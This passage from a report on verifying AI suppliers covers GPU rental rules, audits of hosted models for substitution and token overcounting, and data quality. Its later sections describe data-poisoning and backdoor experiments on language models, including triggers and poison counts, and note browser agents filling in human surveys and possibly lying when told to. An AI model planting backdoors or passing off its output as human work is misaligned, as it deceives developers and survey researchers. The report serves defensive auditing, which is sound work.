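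The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts to serve a restricted customer above the limit, it needs permission. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign.

Whether the earlier rentals broke the law is disputed. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited them. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it the power to prohibit such rentals. A data centre operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2024 could reasonably have thought this was legal. An AI developer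 can avoid a similar argument by stating in the contract whether the supplier may let anyone else use reserved chips, including when they are idle.

The new record-keeping could also help developers. A data centre that has to know who uses its chips could give each customer a log showing, for every hour, whether a given GPU was used by that customer, used by another customer or idle. The data centre could replace other customers' names with codes. It would still write the log itself, so the developer would need something to compare it with.

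### Balancing the books

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether a country has diverted plutonium or uranium from civilian plants that handle tonnes of it. They take the stock at the beginning of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out to get the stock the plant should have. They compare this with the measured stock and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

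The example below is hypothetical. It assumes that every measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5%, and that the errors are independent.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 2.5 |
| Received | 4,000 | 20 |
| Shipped | 3,900 | 19.5 |
| Closing stock according to the records | 600 | |
| Measured closing stock | 590 | 3 |
| Unaccounted for | 10 | 28 |

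The last standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the four squared errors. The accounts show 10 kg missing, but errors alone would often produce a gap that large. If the inspectors accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, they should raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds about 46 kg, which is 1.645 standard deviations.

The agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as the rough amount needed for a bomb. If someone stole 8 kg from this plant, the alarm would go off about 9% of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had stolen anything. A thief would have to take about 93 kg for the chance of an alarm to reach 95%. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone opened a container even when the balance looks normal.

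Large gaps can also have innocent causes. In 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had a discrepancy of about 70 kg of plutonium, which its operator attributed to material stuck inside the equipment. The operator had to clean and remeasure the equipment to resolve the discrepancy.

This method works better for GPU-hours than for plutonium, because a clock can measure GPU-hours almost exactly. Suppose a developer leases 1,000 H100s for a 30-day month, or 720,000 GPU-hours. The developer's own software shows that the chips were available to it for 690,000 GPU-hours, and the supplier reports 30,000 GPU-hours of repairs. The account balances, but the supplier could have reported diverted hours as repairs.

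Electricity use offers a partial check. An H100 under full load draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so 30,000 hours of someone else's work would use about 21 megawatt-hours, compared with about 480 for the developer's own work. If the developer could predict its own consumption with a standard deviation of 3%, or about 14 megawatt-hours, the extra 21 would look suspicious but fall short of the 5% alarm threshold. A meter on each rack would be much better than one on the building, because a rack that is supposed to be out for repair shouldn't draw full power for days.

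The method can't detect copied data, because a vendor's account of its tasks balances however many copies it sells.

It can detect some substitution, though, because a data supplier does use up its workers' time and its own money. A vendor that bills for 10,000 tasks written by doctors should have paid doctors for about 10,000 tasks. Op4G's payments to the ants would have shown that a small group of people, including some of its own managers, were paid for an implausible number of surveys. An auditor who matched payments to respondents could have found this without reading any answers. To evade that audit, the conspirators would have had to invent payees too, or spread the work among many more people, each of whom could report them.

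### Who reports fraud

Tips expose more fraud cases than audits do. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, and external audit 2%, although 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts.

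That comparison is a little unfair to external auditors, who mainly check whether accounts are accurate and don't examine every payment. The survey covers people who defraud their own employers, and a supplier that cheats a customer may behave differently. Its employees may benefit from the fraud and have less reason to report it. Several people at Op4G knew about the scheme and it still lasted for years, though a tip may have ended it.

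Even so, outsiders can know a lot. In the survey, 34% of tips came from people outside the organisation, mostly customers and vendors. For an AI developer, the equivalent sources would be a supplier's contractors, its former staff, and rival suppliers who hear what it is offering. Rivals have an incentive to exaggerate, so the developer should treat their tips as a reason to check.

Workers often can't tell from a project's name who the client is, so a developer could require its suppliers to give every worker the address of an independent reporting service that can match project names to clients. In the ACFE cases, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with such a channel may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

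Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 6 or 7 for those caught by surveillance or automated monitoring. But surveillance and automated monitoring together exposed only about 5% of cases. They may be faster because they catch the kinds of fraud that leave an obvious trace early on, such as a sudden jump in the number of records an agent opens.

### What transfers to AI suppliers

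The lesson that applies most directly to AI developers is that the buyer should choose what to check, and the supplier shouldn't know the choice in advance. L-3's supplier picked the test sample, and Op4G coached people to pass checks it knew about. If a developer is already testing data or GPUs, selecting them at random adds almost no cost. Random selection also works for checks on staff.

L-3 eventually discovered fake chips because they failed in cockpits. Waiting for failures is a poor way to detect resold data or copied model weights, because both keep working. The developer has to look for signs of resale or copying, with test purchases or access logs, or rely on someone to report it.

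The records also make audits look more effective than they are, because they include only cheats who were caught. Suppose 100 suppliers cheat clumsily and each have a 50% chance of exposure, while another 100 cheat carefully and each have a 5% chance. On average, the records will include 50 clumsy cheats and 5 careful ones, so 91% of known cases will be clumsy, although only half of all cheats are. A developer that designed its audits around the known cases would be much better prepared to catch clumsy cheating, such as taking photographs in plain view, than to catch a supplier that had learned from the same court files how others were exposed.

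## Tests of live services: is the buyer getting the model and machines paid for?

Court files cover only the suppliers that got caught. With hosted models, researchers can avoid that bias by testing every host they can buy from. They need an ordinary account and a few dollars' worth of requests, and the host doesn't have to cooperate or know about the test.

### Why a host would serve something else

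Large models are expensive to run. One recommended set-up for Moonshot's Kimi K2 needs at least 16 GPUs (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Ventor-QTest*). Kimi K2 is an open model, meaning anyone can download its weights, so many companies host it and compete on price. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found that prices for the same open model can differ thirtyfold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts.

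A host can cut its costs by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 instead of two. The compressed model usually answers almost as well. A host can save more by serving a smaller or older model, and it can do this for only some requests. If it sends a tenth of them to a model that costs a third as much to run, it cuts its running costs by about 7%.

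A developer that rents a hosted model to grade answers in training could train its own model on the grader's mistakes if the host substitutes a weaker model. Substitution also hurts developers of open models that other companies host, because users who get bad answers may blame the model instead of the host.

### Telling a substitute from a different setting

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem formally. Suppose a host answers a share ρ of requests with a substitute and the rest with the model it advertises. The probability that the buyer receives text y in reply to prompt x is then

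P_seen(y | x) = (1 − ρ) · P_claimed(y | x) + ρ · P_substitute(y | x)

The buyer wants to find out whether ρ is zero without knowing which substitute the host might be using. The smaller ρ is, the more closely the mixture resembles the real model.

Honest hosts make this harder by running the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how varied the model's word choices are), some penalise repetition, and some add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. Each choice changes the text that comes back, so an auditor has to compare the host with a range of legitimate set-ups.

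In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin published an early test, "model equality testing", which sends the same prompts to a host and to a single trusted copy of the model. It counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source agree more than answers from different sources, the host may be running something else. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, the test shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the gap. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, each being one host's service for one model.

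Some of those 11 hosts may have been honest. When Wang and colleagues added hidden system prompts to models without changing the weights, model equality testing wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and a newer test that also relies on text did so 53% of the time. Their own method gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. It reduced false alarms to 7% and still told apart all 630 pairs of different models they tried.

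Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing can also miss substitution. When a fifth of a host's answers came from an 8-bit version of a large model, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Other simple checks did no better against compression. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit from full-precision text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking a model its name doesn't reveal compression either, and a hidden system prompt can make it give the wrong name.

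A difference that is this hard to find may still matter to a buyer, because small differences may add up in long tasks. Wu and colleagues tested seven hosted DeepSeek services and found little relation between how far a service deviated from a trusted copy and how well it scored on hard science questions. On Terminal-Bench, where a model works through long jobs on a command line, services with occasional large deviations did worse as the tasks gave them more chances to go wrong. Seven services are too few for a conclusive result, but a developer that uses a hosted model for long tasks should test it on long tasks.

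### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to tolerate differences in output that don't come from cheating, yet still catch a host that uses a different model for only some of its answers. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, so the test works for open models and for a developer's own models.

The auditor sends the host ordinary prompts, 200 in the main experiment, and keeps one answer to each. It then runs the claimed model over each answer on its own GPU to find the probability the model gives each token. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6.

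Some surprise is normal, because models pick tokens partly at random. The test therefore subtracts the surprisal the model would expect at each position and divides the total by its standard deviation:

z(T) = Σ [s_t(T) − H_t(T)] / √[Σ σ_t²(T)]

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, H_t is its expected value, σ_t² is its variance, and T is the temperature. For example, if an answer's surprisals add up to 40, but their expected total under the claimed model is 25 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is 3, a score that the claimed model's answers would rarely reach.

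The auditor doesn't know what temperature the host used, so it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 z-scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that make all the answers a little more or less surprising. A substitute model that writes only some of the answers leaves individual outliers, which no single temperature can remove, so the test counts the answers with z above 3.

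To decide how many outliers should flag a host, the auditor generates answers from its own copy under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each set-up, it finds the number of outliers that honest audits exceed no more than 5% of the time, and it uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 5, so six outliers would flag a host. If the host uses a substitute for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and roughly 30% of those have to be outliers for the test to flag the host.

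TokenRhythm checked for false alarms on 26 OpenRouter endpoints that it classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B. It tried short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and long ones of up to 400 tokens at each host's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate for any Qwen endpoint was 3.5% on short answers and 0.2% on long ones. For Gemma, the highest rates were 0.3% on short answers and 6.9% on long ones.

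To measure the test's power, it mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. The table gives the chance that the test raises a flag with 200 requests when 10% of the answers come from a substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
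| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of the 16 test conditions. It did worst against Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, and on long answers it completely missed the version served on the developer's platform. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, it caught that version only 7% of the time. The same release from an outside host was much easier to catch. On short answers, where TokenRhythm fixed the model's settings, the two versions were about equally detectable, so the developer platform's default settings probably explain the difference. A dishonest host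 could look for settings that hide a substitute.

The false-alarm rates also depend on which hosts count as honest. TokenRhythm judged this from the hosts' own documentation and a short probe. It separately analysed ten endpoints that compressed the model to 4 bits, said they added a system prompt, or ignored the requested temperature. In 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, the test flagged one Qwen host that added its own prompt. But it almost never flagged the three other Qwen hosts that used 4-bit weights, so a developer can't rely on this test to check whether it got the full precision it paid for.

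An audit requires less than $0.16 in requests and two to eight minutes of GPU time, so a developer could run one every day. After calibrating the test on similar prompts, the developer could also score the answers it already gets in normal use.

### Hosts of open models

Market-wide audits suggest that outright substitution is rare among hosts of open models on OpenRouter. Parikh identifies a model by asking it to name things such as a smell, a poet or a villain in one word. Most models give similar answers, but each has its own pattern, and 40 answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. In October 2026, Parikh put 96 such questions, four times each, to 96 endpoints serving 13 open models. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 endpoints matched the model they advertised.

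One of the other four sold Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but returned answers from Google's Gemma 4. Two of three replies to a question about the model's name identified it as Gemma 4. The bills were the best evidence. Models split text into tokens differently, and the host charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, exactly the same as Gemma 4 hosts. Other Maverick hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21.

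The host told Parikh that it served Meta's official 8-bit release, but it did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint. On the day of the audit, four of ten requests that left the choice of host to OpenRouter had returned Gemma's token counts. Users could therefore have received the wrong model without choosing that host.

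The second mismatch, a Kimi K2.5 endpoint, was probably the right model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the other two mismatches. One was a service run by the developer Mistral itself, which may have been serving either a newer release under the old name or the right model with some added text.

This leaves one clear substitution among 96 endpoints, or about 1%. But the method identifies the closest known model, so it would usually miss a compressed version of the advertised model, or a host that used a different model for only a tenth of its answers.

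### Resellers of closed models

Resellers of closed models did much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers don't offer them. It found 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

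They tested eight models at each of three services. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) failed the identity check, and another three gave answers unusually different from the official model's. In a trial with known models, the check wrongly flagged 3% of cases in which the model was the one claimed. At that rate, if all 24 endpoints had served the models they advertised, fewer than one would have failed on average. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model.

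In four of the 11 failures, though, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Saving money can't easily explain those cases. The hosts may have sent requests to the wrong model by mistake, or the check may have confused closely related models.

The identity check also missed one of the most serious problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the check identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The cause could be a setting, shortened answers, or a substitute model that the check didn't recognise. A buyer should therefore test both how well a service does the job and which model it appears to run.

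Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found a similar spread among ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. A classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways selling GPT-5, it recognised at least 89% of answers from five, but less than half from each of three others, with the lowest at 13%.

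A gateway can also save money by dropping the earlier parts of a long conversation. Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o a user's preference, changed it midway and asked for it at turn 24 of a 25-turn conversation. OpenAI's service answered correctly in all five trials, while one gateway did so in only one trial. That gateway may have dropped earlier turns or used a weaker model.

These results are weak evidence about the large cloud companies that supply most frontier developers. They matter more to a developer whose data vendor uses a cheap reseller to check tasks or grade answers, because the vendor may not know which model the reseller ran.

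### Moonshot's checks on hosts of its models

A developer that releases an open model has its own reason to test hosts. In 2025, Moonshot AI complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. Its public test concentrates on tool calls, which are requests a model sends to other software, such as to run a search, and which must follow an exact format. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a host a fixed set of prompts, then compares the timing and content of the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

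An honest host can fail this test badly. A programmer ran it on a genuine copy of Kimi K2 served with vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, and described the result in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. In about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the copy on vLLM made 218.

The programmer traced the failures to small faults in the software around the model. One fault left out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. Another garbled empty messages, and a third threw away tool calls whose labels were slightly wrong. After repairs, 1,007 of the model's 1,325 tool calls were valid (76%). In many of the remaining failures, the model tried to use a tool that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with extra software.

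Moonshot investigated odd benchmark scores and also found that many came from wrong settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It now has six tests, including long maths problems that expose damage from compression and image tasks that expose faulty preprocessing. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before the models reach users.

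Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, so it gains customers when other hosts look bad. But it has also helped repair the software those hosts use, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to discredit them. A developer that gets a bad result from a host could copy this approach and send the host the failing requests before accusing it. An honest host can usually find the fault and show that the repaired service passes.

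### Overcounted tokens

Hosts count the tokens they charge for, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens, and a dishonest host reports the same text as seven.

Buyers can check even less when a model reasons before it answers, because many services charge for every reasoning token but show only a summary. In one example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), a single request used 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a host could overcharge. It could report more tokens than the model generated, or it could make the model produce useless reasoning and charge for that. The second method is harder to prove because the model did generate the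 tokens.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three proposed methods for auditing token counts and found that all of them relied on figures from the host. In the most permissive case, a host could raise an honest $100 bill to about $1,569 without detection. Even when the buyer could read all the reasoning, the host could overcount by about 51%. These figures come from experiments and don't show that any company has inflated its counts.

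Evidence from live services is more mixed. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 services and found behaviour consistent with deliberate padding in seven. Its test adds an instruction to write more, as a dishonest host might already have done. If the host has already made the model write as much as it can, the added instruction should have little effect. A naturally long-winded model might respond the same way, so padding by the seven services is suspected rather than proven.

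Lin and colleagues compared the ten gateways' bills for GPT-4o with their published prices. Eight matched exactly, one charged 7.6% too much, and one charged $11.09 for use that should have cost $6.81, or 63% too much. They calculated the correct price from the gateways' own token counts, so a gateway that overcounted tokens would still have passed. One of the eight that matched reported about 365,000 output tokens for the test, compared with about 201,000 for OpenAI's own service, though its answers may have been longer.

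A buyer can catch some overcounting by sending the same message to several hosts of the same model. Parikh found that 19 of 95 endpoints charged for more input tokens than other hosts. Fifteen of the 19 were serving the right model, and the extra tokens could come from added instructions or a different message format. Some developers also add text. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 through OpenRouter was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. The host processes the added text, so charging for it isn't necessarily dishonest, but it raises the bill, so a buyer should compare the price of a whole request instead of the price per token.

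### Rented clusters

Developers that rent whole clusters can look up independent ratings of providers before they sign. The best known is ClusterMAX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The November 2025 edition covered 84 providers, according to the firm's *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, and the ratings were updated in April 2026. SemiAnalysis rates providers on ten criteria, including security, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring and price, and also collects feedback from customers.

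Some of ClusterMAX's criteria bear directly on whether a developer gets the computing power it pays for. One is how fast the GPUs exchange data, since a slow connection can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Another is whether the provider automatically checks for failing machines. SemiAnalysis found that providers renting out both Nvidia and AMD chips often lacked detailed monitoring and automatic repairs for the AMD ones. A developer that rents AMD chips may therefore need to build more of its own monitoring.

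But the ratings compare providers with one another and don't certify any particular lease. A provider could earn a top rating and later give one customer too few working GPUs. It might also prepare its best machines if it knew SemiAnalysis was about to test them.

The developer can run similar tests on the machines it rents. The GPU name a machine reports is weak evidence, because whoever controls the machine can change it. Speed is much harder to fake. For example, the standard server version of the H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, while a cheaper version with the same 80 gigabytes of memory reads about 2. If a seller on a rental marketplace listed the cheaper card as the faster one, a test lasting a few seconds would expose it. A faster chip could imitate a slower one, but the seller would rarely gain from that.

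A short test measures only what the GPUs can do at that moment. A developer's own training run is a better check because it keeps the chips busy for weeks and slows down if someone else uses them. Secret reuse is easier when reserved machines sit idle. A developer could make it easier to detect by starting small jobs on idle GPUs at random times and recording how quickly each starts and how fast it runs.

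### Hosts that recognise a test

A host that can recognise a test can send it to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues point out that this would defeat any fixed set of public questions. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the host works out what they look like. A host could recognise Parikh's questions because they are public and because few customers ask a model to name a villain in one word.

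The best answer is to make tests indistinguishable from normal use. A developer can take prompts from its real work, send them through its usual account and spread them over the day. Spreading them out matters because a host may substitute a cheaper model only when it is busy. If it did this for all requests during 2.4 hours a day, an audit at one random moment would have a 10% chance of falling within that time. An audit of 200 requests spread evenly over 24 hours would receive about 20 answers from the cheaper model, the same number as in the main API-TAIL experiment.

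Testing real traffic doesn't detect copying. A host that saves every prompt it receives, including the developer's grading instructions, can return exactly the same answers as one that deletes them. Speed tests don't reveal copied model weights either. A buyer's requests also can't reveal what a supplier does with machines the buyer isn't using. Evidence of these activities has to come from inside the data centre, for example from access logs or attestation, and both require the supplier's cooperation.

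## Experiments on tampered, machine-written and copied data

A developer that buys training data can inspect the whole product, unlike one that rents a hosted model. But it can still miss a few hundred tampered documents among millions, or text that a well-paid expert had a chatbot write, and it can't see whether a competitor has a copy. Researchers have studied these problems by creating them on purpose, so that they know the right answer and can count how often a check finds it.

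### How much tampered data it takes

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Most of the experiments plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. A developer's usual tests don't include the trigger, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be hundreds of millions of tokens. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents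 that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The team also experimented with fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These examples are closer to what data suppliers sell. The team taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Contractors often write fine-tuning data, and the team noted that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors.

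A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to plant and does little damage. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened such a backdoor.

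In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour, producing an attacker's command, would survive later training on clean data. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. One trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might type innocently. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests containing this trigger, and about half the time on a single try. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the 32-try rate was only 10.5%.

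But 250 documents failed to plant the behaviour at any size Hu and colleagues tried. This doesn't refute the 2025 result, because their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. The 250 documents therefore contained about an eighth as much poisoned text, and they had to teach a harder behaviour that would survive more training. With 2,500 documents, roughly the same amount of text as in the 2025 study, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in 32 tries.

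Other results from Hu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a fixed number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a model with 1.7 billion weights produced the command on 20.8% of requests, while one with 4 billion weights, trained on more clean text, did so on 0.8%. But each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of the same set-up sometimes differed several-fold. It is fairly safe to say that a supplier can plant a simple backdoor with a tiny share of the data, but we don't yet know how many documents a dangerous one needs in a much larger model.

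A supplier that wanted to make a model worse at everything would have to tamper with more data, which would give the buyer a better chance of noticing. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured models' general ability to predict clean text and found that it falls further as the share of corrupted training text grows.

Suppliers can also get text into the training data more easily than outsiders can, because they deliver it directly to the developer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied outside attackers who post in public discussion sections, and had to estimate how much of that text would survive web crawling and the developer's filters.

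Reading a random sample helps only when the dataset is small. If a supplier hid 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. Among 10 million, the chance would be about 2.5%. Whoever reads the sample would also have to recognise the poisoned example, and many of Hu and colleagues' documents looked like routine technical notes. Testing the finished models' abilities didn't reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest also limiting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run.

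### Poisoned preference labels

Suppliers also sell preference labels, each recording which of two answers a person preferred. A developer can use these labels to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, and then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. The developer can also train the main model directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

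*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the labels, or 212 pairs, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. On ordinary prompts, its accuracy held up even when 10% of the labels were poisoned. Getting the backdoor into the final chat model required poisoning about 5% of the labels.

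If 20 annotators share a project equally, each supplies 5% of the labels. With 1,000 annotators, 50 would have to act together to control the same share. A developer can therefore protect itself against a rogue worker by limiting each person's share of the labels, but this doesn't help if the company that collects the labels is dishonest.

Whether poisoning works also depends on the training method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that flipping 2% of preference pairs worked under DPO, but flipping 5% failed when they used a reward model. They also planted a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning examples used before preference training. Clean preference training seemed to remove the backdoor, but poisoning a small share of the preference labels brought it back. With a reward model, poisoning either stage alone failed, but poisoning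 both worked on the larger models.

A developer that tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two that are dangerous together. This is mainly a risk when one supplier provides both, because the two sets of poisoned data reinforced each other when they shared a trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues gave them different triggers, as two unconnected attackers would, each set had only its own effect.

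The near-constant number may not apply to preference labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. An annotator who can't add pairs is even more constrained. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers this annotator the most realistic attacker and calculates the fewest labels they would have to change.

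Sanderson and colleagues regard training with an automatic grader as safe from this attack because it uses no preference labels. But a developer that buys RL environments gets the grader from a vendor, who could write it to reward the wrong behaviour, and none of these experiments tested that.

In every experiment here, the researchers poisoned their own data. None of the studies identifies a supplier that has poisoned a developer's data, and the cases against Mercor, Scale AI and Op4G concern leaks, sales and fabricated work. This is only weak evidence that no supplier has poisoned a developer's data, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and a developer that found a backdoor might not announce it.

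### Work that a chatbot did

Substitution is much better documented. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries came from a language model.

A commercial detector had recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers generated with ChatGPT, so they built their own. They trained it on human summaries from an earlier study and on ChatGPT's answers to the same task. The new detector was 97% accurate on abstracts it hadn't seen. As a further check, the researchers recorded workers' keystrokes. Five summaries were typed without pasting, and the detector classed all five as human.

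A developer could build a similar detector for each kind of task it buys, using answers from several models given the same instructions and answers its own staff write under supervision. The 97% is probably too high for this use, because the researchers tested the detector on text from the same model that had supplied its training examples, while a worker could use a different model or rephrase its output.

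Later measurements vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in summer 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, which caters to researchers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating did not guarantee human work. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and some of the Mechanical Turk answers may have come from people clicking at random.

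The researchers relied mainly on records of copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied a long passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every written answer. They also flagged anyone who admitted using AI, which 39% of Mechanical Turk participants and no Prolific participants did.

Speed was a poor clue to machine-written answers. The suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although this difference could have been chance. Yet unusually fast work was one of the two most common signs that researchers relied on in a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written ones, and 28 of those 44 cited speed. The most experienced researchers were more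 likely to have noticed machine-written answers, which suggests that some of the others had missed them.

Prevention has had mixed results. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that asking workers not to use a model and blocking copy and paste cut use from about 30% to about 15%. But workers asked not to use a model also left more of the essential information out of their summaries. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the survey's tracking.

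Agents that operate a web browser could make keystroke records less useful. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three of them to fill out the survey. Google's agent always refused. Anthropic's refused whenever the survey asked for answers without AI, but otherwise often finished it. Its typing produced no paste events, but it produced no normal keyboard events either, and a buyer could check for their absence. The agents nearly always admitted to being AI when the survey asked, but a dishonest worker could tell an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently.

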